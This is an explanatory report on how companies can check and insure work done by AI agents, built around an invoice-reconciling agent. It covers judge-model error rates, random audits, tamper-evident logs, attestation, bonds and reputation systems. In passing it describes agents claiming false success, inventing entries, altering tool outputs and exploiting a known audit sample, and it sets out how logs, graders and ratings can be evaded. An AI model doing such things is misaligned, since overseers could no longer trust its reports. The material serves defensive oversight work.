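The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.391). When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of the same quality who all agreed.

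Models share errors in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

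Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "at least 40 pallets arrived" and "fewer than 40 pallets arrived". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method can't detect the mistake if a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

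### Auditing a random sample

An accountant who can't spend 83 hours on all 1,000 invoices can check a random sample instead. Suppose the agent has falsely marked 20 of the 1,000 invoices as reconciled. The probability that a sample of 50 contains none of them is:

980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 931/951 ≈ 0.355

Checking the sample therefore has a little over a 64% chance of finding at least one false entry. Checking a sample of 150 raises the chance to about 96%.

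| False entries among 1,000 | Sample of 50 (about 4 hours) | Sample of 150 (12.5 hours) | Sample of 300 (25 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 55.7% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 96.3% | 99.9% |

A sample will probably catch false entries if they are widespread, but it can easily miss a few. If the accountant finds nothing wrong in a sample of 150, the company can be 95% confident that the ledger has at most 18 false entries, but one of them could be for 200,000. It therefore makes sense to check every very large invoice and sample only the rest.

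These probabilities assume that a false entry is as likely to be in the sample as a true one. If the agent knows beforehand which 50 invoices the accountant will check, it can reconcile those properly and invent the other 950. If the agent or its operator picks the sample afterwards, they can leave out the false entries.

The agent should therefore deliver the final ledger before anyone draws the sample, and the company should store a copy that the agent can't change. Someone independent of the agent and its operator should then draw the sample with random numbers. The operator must not be able to reject the sample and ask for another. The accountant should get the documents from the company's systems, not from the agent.

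Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful and concluded that 8 had failed. If the accountant recognises only 70% of the false entries in the sample of 150, the chance of finding at least one falls from 96% to about 89%. The company can estimate this detection rate by planting a few false entries.

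User satisfaction is weaker evidence of a completed task than an audit is. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated customer-service conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of those they found satisfactory.

### Having another model grade the work

A model can check all 1,000 invoices for much less than an accountant would cost. It receives the instructions, the finished work and preferably the source documents, and decides whether to accept each item. It can also run its own tests.

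An LLM judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges of agents that operate phones. On four sets of runs, the best judge was right 88% to 95% of the time. One typical error was to mark a successful run as failed because the change, such as a deleted database item, was not visible on the screen.

In Advani's customer-service conversations, model judges were much worse at telling false claims of success from real successes. The best combination of judge and prompt ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a real success at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise this above 65%. They tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished. The five judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so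 current models may do better.

Shen, Zhang and Wang tested newer reviewers in November 2026. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models 90 code changes that had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. By a stricter standard, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, for about $0.12 per review. At low effort, it accepted 37 wrong ones. Medium effort was almost as good as high and cost about 20% less.

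For 32 of the 55 changes that the stricter standard marked wrong, the problem description may not have required what the failed test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. A ledger could have the same problem if the grader and the company disagreed about whether a partial delivery counts as a match.

A grader's error rate can also change when the agent does. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on the work of 35 coding agents and found that they accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent. Correcting the judges' results with error rates measured on an older version of the agent raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. If the operator switches the accounts agent to a new model, an accountant should check a fresh sample of its work before the company relies on the old grader.

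A different kind of automated grader may miss most of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

### Helping people decide what to review

In a debate, one model argues that the work is correct, another argues that it is not, and a person or a third model decides. This should make flaws easier to recognise, because somebody has pointed them out. For example, an accountant who wouldn't have opened delivery record 417 can quickly confirm an objection that it shows 31 pallets. But Gorbett and colleagues note that debate, like other methods that use models to check models, relies on the check staying informative when the model is wrong. If both debaters misread the record in the same way, neither will raise the objection with the accountant.

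Advani trained small statistical programs to recognise AI agents' false claims of success from the words in a conversation or the sequence of tool calls. When these programs and the best model judge each flagged the same number of runs for human review, the programs found four to eight times as many false successes. They were also about 3,300 times faster than a call to a model judge.

These programs learn from runs whose outcome someone has already checked, and they may not transfer to other kinds of work. Gorbett and colleagues trained a similar detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% on new ones. The company would need to train its detector on its own past reconciliations.

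An accountant with time to check 150 invoices could check the 100 that a detector flags as most suspicious and a random 50 of the rest. The flagged invoices will probably contain more errors, but they aren't representative of the whole ledger. The accountant can use the random 50 to estimate how many errors the detector missed.

### Making payment depend on the check

A bank statement can expose a wrong payment only after the money has gone, so the company should do as much checking as it can before the agent pays anyone. If the agent only proposes a list of payments, the gate can enforce the result of the check:

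1. The agent submits its ledger and the list of payments. A program computes a fingerprint of these files, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character.
2. Ordinary code checks totals, duplicates and quantities, and an accountant audits a random sample.
3. If the files pass, the program saves the fingerprint in a register that the agent can't edit.
4. When somebody asks to make the payments, the gate computes the fingerprint again and blocks them unless it is in the register.

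Without the fingerprint, the agent could have one list checked and then pay a different one. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a completed check should also release the payment for the agent's own work.

How many inaccurate ledgers pass depends on the check. If the check requires a random sample of 150 entries to contain no false ones, a ledger with five false entries still passes 44% of the time.

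The same applies when the condition is a model's approval. Let w be the share of submitted work that is wrong, m the share of wrong work that the grader accepts, and f the share of correct work that it rejects. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then:

wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f))

For Opus 5.5 at high effort, m (the share of wrong changes accepted) is 45% and f (the share of correct changes rejected) is 6%. If 16.7% of the submitted code changes are wrong, about 8.8% of the accepted ones will be wrong too, even if the gate blocks every change the reviewer rejects.

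## Proving what the agent ran and did

Suppose the company hired its accounts agent from an outside operator, and the report states that a named model opened all 1,000 delivery records. Checking the ledger can reveal wrong entries, but not whether the agent opened the records or which model the operator used. That requires evidence about the run itself, and usually the company gets only a log written by the operator's own software. Agents can also interfere with such records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

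### Chaining the entries of a log

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a fingerprint like the one for the approved payment list. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version shows how the chain works. The starting hash is 0, and for each payment the new hash is the remainder when (7 × previous hash + amount) is divided by 997.

| Payment | Amount | 7 × previous hash + amount | New hash |
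|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12 |
| 2 | 2,650 | 2,734 | 740 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 8,280 | 304 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 3,328 | 337 |

If somebody changes payment 2 to 1,650, its hash should be 737, but the log has 740. If they correct that hash too, the hash of payment 3 should be 283 instead of 304, so they have to recompute every later hash. Deleting payment 2 is just as visible, because payment 3 would then follow payment 1 and its hash should be 193.

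Anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the chain, which would then end in 190 instead of 337. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that such a rewrite of its own chained log is detectable only if somebody outside has kept the old final hash. Hua and colleagues' system signs the latest hash and the record count after every action, and sends both to the user.

The saved hash also protects the end of the log. Without it, someone could delete payment 4 and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry. Their full system also groups events into batches and publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, which reveals tampering with the last entry too.

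This takes little time, storage or money. Their recorder adds about 48 microseconds and stores 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. For a run with 5,000 tool calls, that is about a quarter of a second, 2.6 MB and 11 cents. But the operator has to record the events. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, leaves its log of model calls off by default, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

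### Entries that are missing or false

If the agent makes a fifth payment by a route that bypasses the recorder, the four hashes in the table do not change. If the agent logs "40 pallets received" when 31 arrived, the chain protects the false entry as well as it would a true one.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a program that runs a model as a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider and made aider write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and adding a sentence the model never produced in the other half. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

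Records can also lose content without any sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding program, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had such gaps. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered records. When models read 115 altered records and the 115 originals, one flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Comparing the records with a ledger kept outside the agent's software worked far better. In one set of runs, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

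Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor needs some independent evidence. If the operator can leave a forbidden action out of its log without changing any independent record, the auditor cannot soundly conclude that the agent kept the rule, even if the log is signed.

Disproving a claim takes less evidence than proving one. If a person must approve every outside email, one email with no approval on file shows that the rule was broken, provided the approval file is complete. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. This doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the account.

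The bank statement is already an independent record of the accounts agent's payments. For the delivery records, the company could use its document server's access log, as long as the operator can't edit it.

### Receipts from the services the agent calls

A receipt is a signed record of a single tool call, and its value depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs each receipt. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't fabricate a receipt for a search it never made. If the model reports five results but the receipt records three, the software can catch the mismatch. However, the operator has the key, so a dishonest operator can sign false receipts.

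In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's call holds the signing key and signs a receipt for the call. The receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log. The owner later finds it there, checks the service's signature and decrypts it.

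Suppose a logistics firm holds the delivery records and its server signs a receipt for each one it sends. If the company has 1,000 receipts whose hashes match the records, it can establish that the server sent all 1,000 records to the agent. The bank could sign receipts for payments in the same way.

The company then has to trust these services and the registry that lists their keys. A service could conspire with the operator or unknowingly sign for an incorrect delivery record. An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt. The public log might also return only 900 of the 1,000 receipts. All 900 would verify, so the company would notice the gap only if it knew how many to expect.

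Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one takes 0.28, so computing time isn't the main obstacle. No service had adopted the design when Figuera published it in May 2026, and services have little reason to do extra work for somebody else's audit.

### Silent replacement of the model

A receipt shows which call the agent made, but not which model chose it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money unnoticed. The provider can substitute a smaller model, store the advertised model's numbers at lower precision, cut reasoning time, drop earlier parts of the conversation, or return a cached answer to a similar request. Even the operator may not know about such a change. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps the model to cut costs.

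The company can send test questions that the two models are known to answer differently. If 5% of requests go to the cheaper model and each test identifies the model perfectly, 50 tests have a 92% chance of catching at least one replacement (1 − 0.95^50). In practice, a single answer rarely identifies the model so clearly, and an operator that recognises the tests can send them all to the right model. Song considers occasional replacement undetectable from the text alone.

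Another method, TOPLOC, records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which a verifier with the same weights (the numbers that make up the model) can approximately reproduce. A verifier can also rerun the request with the same random seed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes activation fingerprints as taking little computation but providing only statistical evidence. Fingerprinting and rerunning both require the weights and the full prompt, so a customer of a closed model can't use them. Several providers can also run the same request and compare results. This works if at least one is honest, but normally only one company serves a closed model.

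### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the code and data loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The company checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the whole procedure took about 1.18 seconds on a machine with a secure Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200, a chip for running models.

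For the accounts agent, attestation could cover the model's weights, the code that runs the loop, and the gate. An identity check can't replace this because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes, an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. Results should also be signed with a key created inside the secure area, because otherwise the operator could attest one machine and do the work on another.

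Attestation can also make logs more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls inside the secure area, so that an outsider can check that it is an unmodified copy of the published program. The operator then can't quietly switch off recording, though a channel outside the secure area could still bypass the gateway.

The company has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, as well as the isolation. noze quotes an NVIDIA document on the earlier H100 chip that excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee. This exclusion matters when the operator being checked owns the machine. The company also needs to know what the approved software does, because its hash will match even if the software is flawed.

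*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that also attests an agent's conduct, by checking whether the agent's observed actions satisfy limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. For an accounts agent, such limits could rule out paying an unknown supplier, but they would probably still allow the agent to open a delivery record and enter the wrong quantity.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

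A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing about the values the provider keeps secret.

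The company still has to know that the commitment belongs to the model named in the report. Anyone can check some kinds of commitment by recomputing them if the model's weights are published, but the developer of a closed model has to vouch for the commitment.

These proofs have become much faster. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. They are only roughly comparable because the tests used different hardware and security levels.

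| System | Model | Proving time per token | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 seconds | 141 MB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 seconds | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 0.009 seconds | 19 MB |

With Sable, proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. With FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, it takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long. Sable's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) costs 6.4 cents. If the accounts agent needed only one such request per invoice, proofs for 1,000 invoices would cost $64 and take up about 141 GB, and checking them would take one processor core more than five hours. A real agent would probably need several requests per invoice.

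The proofs also cover less than a customer might expect. Sable works on a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and its top choice for the next token matches the ordinary model's in 86.3% of cases. The operator would have to serve that version to its customers. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that each proof checks only one token by default, and that a reply cut short passes as a complete one.

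Checking a random part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, though its guarantee depends partly on the assumption that different models' internal activity can be told apart. Song's system also checks random samples, but it takes them from the calculation the provider ordinarily runs. Its default settings could let a provider skip just under half of the computation and still pass, but they are strict enough to catch a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model.

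An operator could supply 1,000 receipts for delivery records and a full proof that the named model wrote the report with those records in its input, and the report could still be false. The model may not have used every record, since text can be in the input without affecting the answer. The records themselves may also contain errors, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs from what the proof covers.

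### Full records and privacy

A complete trace of the run would contain suppliers' prices, bank details and perhaps information about a delivery driver's health. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the chain. They store the contents separately and encrypt each entry with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys. But a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open everything in it.

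This arrangement would also work for a random audit. The operator would publish the final hash before the company draws its sample, then reveal only the sampled entries.

Hashes can leak information too. If an entry contains only a supplier's name and an amount, somebody with a list of suppliers could hash likely combinations until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each entry prevents this. Figuera's receipts hide their contents, but the public part reveals which service signed each one and which receipts used the same authorisation, so an observer could count how often one agent called a bank.

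The company may also have to delete personal data while keeping its logs. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but leaves their hashes, so the company can still verify the chain. It can then prove that an entry existed, but not what it contained. An erased entry will help in a supplier's payment dispute two years later only if the supplier or the bank has kept a copy that matches the hash.

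## Making bad work costly: escrow, bonds, insurance and reputation

A company can learn from an audit or a signed log that an outside operator did poor work, but the operator has little reason to do better unless it loses something as a result. The company can withhold the fee, demand a deposit, buy insurance or warn other customers. Whether any of these is enough depends largely on how often somebody can prove the work was bad.

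### Why careful operators leave the market

George Akerlof's 1970 economics paper "The Market for Lemons", named after the American slang for bad cars, used second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a careful reconciliation is worth 1,000 to the company and costs the operator 800 to produce, while a careless one is worth 400 and costs 300. If half the operators are careful and the company can't tell which, a reconciliation is worth 700 on average, so the company won't pay more than that. Careful operators would lose at least 100 on every job, so they leave. The company then offers at most 400, because only careless operators remain, even though it would have paid 900 for work it knew was careful.

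In June 2026 Mittal applied the idea to agents that advertise their own skills. Agent discovery protocols let an agent list a skill, but have no field for how often it gets the right answer. Since changing an advertisement is free, every operator would copy any wording that earned more trust. Advertisements therefore can't separate good operators from bad ones, and an operator that spends money on reliability earns no more than one that doesn't.

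According to Mittal, honest advertising becomes worthwhile when an agent loses more by keeping up a false claim than it gains. Real tests help because agents without the skill find them harder to pass. In Mittal's simulation, reliable agents were right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. With unverified claims, the reliability customers got soon fell to 55%. When agents lost 1.5 times what they gained from a false claim, reliability stayed near 92%. Mittal chose all these numbers, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

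### How much the operator must stand to lose

The deterrence condition from the Cournot experiment also applies to a hired operator. If cheating saves the operator g and the company can prove it with probability q, the operator must stand to lose an amount L such that:

q × L ≥ g, so L ≥ g/q

If an operator saves 100 by using a cheaper model and the company can prove it one time in five, the operator must stand to lose 500 when it is proved. If the company withholds a fee of 200 until the check is over, that fee counts towards the 500, and the operator needs to post a bond for the other 300. If the company pays the fee in advance and can't recover it, the bond has to be 500.

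*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for supply chains, gives a lower figure for cases where detection also reverses the gain. The loss only has to exceed g(1 − q)/q, which is 400 here. This would apply to a stolen payment that the bank can recover, but not to an operator that saved money on computing, because it keeps the savings even if the company catches it.

Wrongful findings raise the figure. If the check also condemns an honest operator with probability w, honesty no longer avoids the whole penalty, and the condition becomes:

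L ≥ g/(q − w)

With w at 5%, the operator must stand to lose 667 instead of 500. An honest operator then loses 33 per job on average and has to add that to its price. If honest and dishonest operators fail the check equally often, no bond is large enough to deter cheating. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio and points out that the penalty must be large enough for whichever form of cheating is hardest to deter.

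The operator of the accounts agent may gain most by skipping the whole job. Suppose careful work costs the operator 5 per invoice and an accountant checks a random 150 of the 1,000 entries. Inventing one entry saves 5 and has a 15% chance of being caught, so a penalty of just over 33 is enough to deter it. Inventing all 1,000 saves 5,000 and is certain to be caught, so the penalty must exceed 5,000. The company can deter both without a bond by withholding a fee of more than 5,000 until the check is done. But if a single false entry forfeits the fee, an honest operator whose ledger contains five mistakes has a 56% chance of losing it. The company could tolerate one or two errors in the sample, but this would weaken the deterrent against small-scale cheating.

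The chance of proving bad work also depends on the kind of check. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system for governing agents, estimates the chance of detecting one type of manipulation at about zero to over 90%, depending on the check. It lowers these estimates when some of the checkers might collude.

### Operators that can disappear

The operator has to deposit the bond before starting work, because a claim for 500 is worthless against an operator that has closed down and returned under another name.

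*AME* (2026) shows, in a model of markets for AI services, that lost future business can replace part of the bond. If proven cheating would cost the operator 150 in future profits, the bond in the example falls from 300 to 150. An operator that can easily start again with a clean record loses none of those profits and should post the full 300.

Large bonds can be expensive. If the company could prove only one case of cheating in 1,000, the operator would have to put 100,000 at risk. At 6% interest, locking up that sum for a month costs about 500, more than the whole fee of 200. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models reputation among agents without lasting identities, warns that a very large stake could defeat its purpose by making honest work less attractive, but leaves that case for future work.

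Even a well-chosen bond may not compensate the company, because a shortcut that saves the operator 100 might lead to 30,000 in wrong payments. The prospect of losing a bond of 500 also won't prevent a mistake the operator didn't know how to avoid.

### Escrow, collateral and underwriting for one job

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines a withheld fee, a deposit and insurance. If the customer risks only the fee, as when an agent writes a report, a third party holds the fee in escrow until the work passes. If the agent has to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can also take on the risk of loss for a premium.

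In their example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant and the agent agree on the task, the deadline and a fee of $2. Both sign a hash of the agreement, so neither can later produce different terms.
2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. The underwriter assesses the job. It asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the agent for $1 in collateral.
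4. Once Andy has paid and the agent has locked up its dollar, the system releases the $10.
5. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the work passes, the agent gets its fee and its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for the lost money up to the policy's limit. The agent can lose its collateral if the policy covers that type of failure.

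If the agent refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel or sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

In the simulations, the underwriter calculates the premium from whatever the collateral doesn't cover:

premium = estimated chance of failure × uncovered amount × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for costs, reserves and profit. For a job involving 10,000 with collateral of 4,000, a 5% chance of failure and a 20% loading, the premium is 0.05 × (10,000 − 4,000) × 1.2 = 360.

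Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter added no loading (a markup over expected losses) to its premiums, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up 1,412 in debt. With a 10% loading, the underwriter finished with a surplus of 3,419. With a 100% loading, customers covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that failed to recognise any of the risk covered 82% of jobs because its premiums were low, and it lost 67,483.

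These results come from invented rules for how customers and agents behave. The loss figures also leave out the premiums that customers paid, so their net gain was less than 61%. Most importantly, the simulation reveals the true outcome of every job, while the company would have to find out for itself whether 40 pallets arrived.

### Verifiable Agent Insurance

Many customers currently have little recourse. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Their alternative, Verifiable Agent Insurance, pays a fixed sum if a program detects that an agent broke a rule its provider had promised it would follow.

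The provider registers a promise, such as "this agent emails only the addresses on this list", and sets a payout. It then deposits a reserve in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money by fixed rules. In the paper's example, the payout is 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and the reserve is 1 ether, enough for ten claims. The contract stores a hash of the rule, so the provider can't quietly weaken it. The user keeps the signed hashes that the system sends after every action.

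A user who suspects a violation files a challenge and posts a small bond. The provider has three days to hand the trace to an independent verifier. If the trace doesn't arrive or doesn't match the signatures, the user wins. Otherwise the verifier runs the rule on the trace. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it didn't, the bond goes to the provider.

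Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the rule checks on runs from three benchmarks. The checks detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 runs without one. They did best on AgentDojo, where they caught more than 90% of successful attacks. In customer-service tasks they caught only 16% to 19% of violations, mostly because customers gave permission in ordinary conversation, which the program couldn't interpret. When the agents recorded permissions in a structured form, overall detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address, which wasn't on the promised list.

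In practice q would be lower than 79.8%, because a user has to suspect a violation before challenging it. If users challenged a quarter of the violations, q would be about 20%, as in the earlier example.

The system covers only rules that a program can check from the trace. For the accounts agent, a gate could have enforced many of these rules beforehand, such as the daily payment limit. But the verifier examines a finished run, so a provider could also promise something that no gate can guarantee, such as a confirmation for every payment by the end of the session. These promises do not cover goods that never arrived, and the payout is the same whether the violation cost the user 10 or 10,000.

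The provider can also empty the reserve before real users claim. If it knows a reliable way to make its agent break the promise, it can trigger the breach in its own sessions and pay itself. Anyone can check the reserve on the blockchain, but it may shrink before they claim.

### Who decides that the work was bad

The Agentic Risk Standard needs an evaluator, Verifiable Agent Insurance needs a verifier that everybody trusts, and a bond between the company and its operator also needs someone to judge the work. If the company decides, it can save 200 and collect another 300 by rejecting good work. An arbitrator chosen and paid by the operator would have a motive to accept bad work. Sending the forfeited bond to a charity would give the company less reason to reject good work, but the bond would then not compensate anyone for bad work.

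Mittal suggests that outside testers publish reproducible records and post their own bonds. This works for tests with known answers, but Mittal concedes that a tester who colludes with an operator can profit for a while, and that some skills are hard to test cheaply. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks with a factual standard of success, which suit strict pass-or-fail contracts, from matters of taste such as designing a logo, which usually need repeated feedback from a person. Most of a reconciliation has a factual standard, but checking it may still require someone to count the stock in the warehouse.

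### Reputation and how to manipulate it

A reputation system collects the results of past jobs for new customers to use. It raises the cost of cheating because an operator with a bad record loses future work. It also costs less than a bond, since nobody has to lock up money.

A good reputation deters cheating only if it is worth more to the operator than the gain from cheating. If a good record is worth 2,000 in future profits, an operator gains by sacrificing it to steal 10,000. An operator can plan this by doing 50 small jobs well and then cheating on a large one. It can also earn a record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Mittal therefore recommends that after a change of model, earlier evidence should not count until the agent has passed new tests.

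Operators can also fake the record. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to hire and praise their own agent. If ratings depend on the number of customers, the attacker can pay themselves through 1,000 accounts and lose only the transaction fees. Even honest ratings can mislead when the work is partly a credence good, such as a reconciliation, because customers can't fully judge its quality even after receiving it.

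### Anduin: ratings from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments alone, to try to make fake customers expensive. It uses 66 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Suppose the company has paid $4 to a service that looks up business registrations. Two other buyers have paid that service $8 and $1, and have paid the same amounts to a currency-rate service that the company has never used. These payments link the company to the currency service through the lookup service and its two other customers. Anduin's simplest version rates the currency service by the largest amount that could flow along these links if each payment sets the capacity of its link. The company's $4 payment limits the flow, so the currency service scores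 4. The version that performed best overall counts the company's link once for each of the two other buyers, which raises the score to 8.

An attacker can create any number of fake buyers, but they help only if they have paid a service the company already uses. That money goes to an honest business, so the attacker loses it. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake service's score can't exceed what the attacker has spent this way, as long as the attacker owns none of the services the company already pays and no honest buyer has paid the fake one.

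The ratings were tested on 813 buyers by checking whether each rating ranked the buyer's next new provider first, out of about 381 candidates on average. The cost to an attacker of reaching the top of all 813 lists was also calculated.

| Rating based on | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by buyers with a provider in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
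| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as the best simple rating and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. An attacker targeting only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would need $291. That amount might deter someone selling one-cent lookups, but hardly someone who hopes to handle a company's payments.

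The test also measured which provider buyers chose next, not whether that provider's work was good. If many customers pay for reconciliations without noticing the errors, their payments will raise the operator's rating. Anduin also can't help a buyer with no payment history, or a new provider that no connected buyer has paid yet.

### When checking costs more than the job

Ramji and colleagues rejected paying to have every job evaluated because an evaluator may charge a minimum of about $1, a hundred times the median payment. Voluntary ratings are cheap, but fewer than 4,000 had been submitted under one registry standard for agents.

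Random checks could still work if the operator has a bond at stake across many jobs. Checking one job in 1,000, at $1 per check, adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each job. If cheating saves half a cent per job and every check is accurate, the operator must stand to lose at least $5 when caught (0.005/0.001) to deter cheating. That is 500 times the price of one job, but a single $5 bond can cover thousands of jobs. For the 1,000 invoices, one mistake can cost thousands of dollars, so the company can afford to check far more often.

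### What insurers sell for agents in 2026

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as sellers of cover for specific AI risks. These include models that perform worse than expected, false output and intellectual property infringement. If an accounts agent invents matches, cover for either of the first two risks could apply, depending on the policy's wording.

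The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance for AI agents to tests of those agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would write a standard for agents, arrange audits that try to make the agents fail, and charge less to insure safer ones. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, announced that it was the first company with such a policy for them. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the policy can cover wrong information given to a customer. AIUC has a conflict of interest because it sets the standard and profits when companies qualify for insurance, but it also stands to lose money if the agents it approves cause many claims.

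Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that also runs the system that blocks calls has a direct reason to make it work well.

### What insurers exclude

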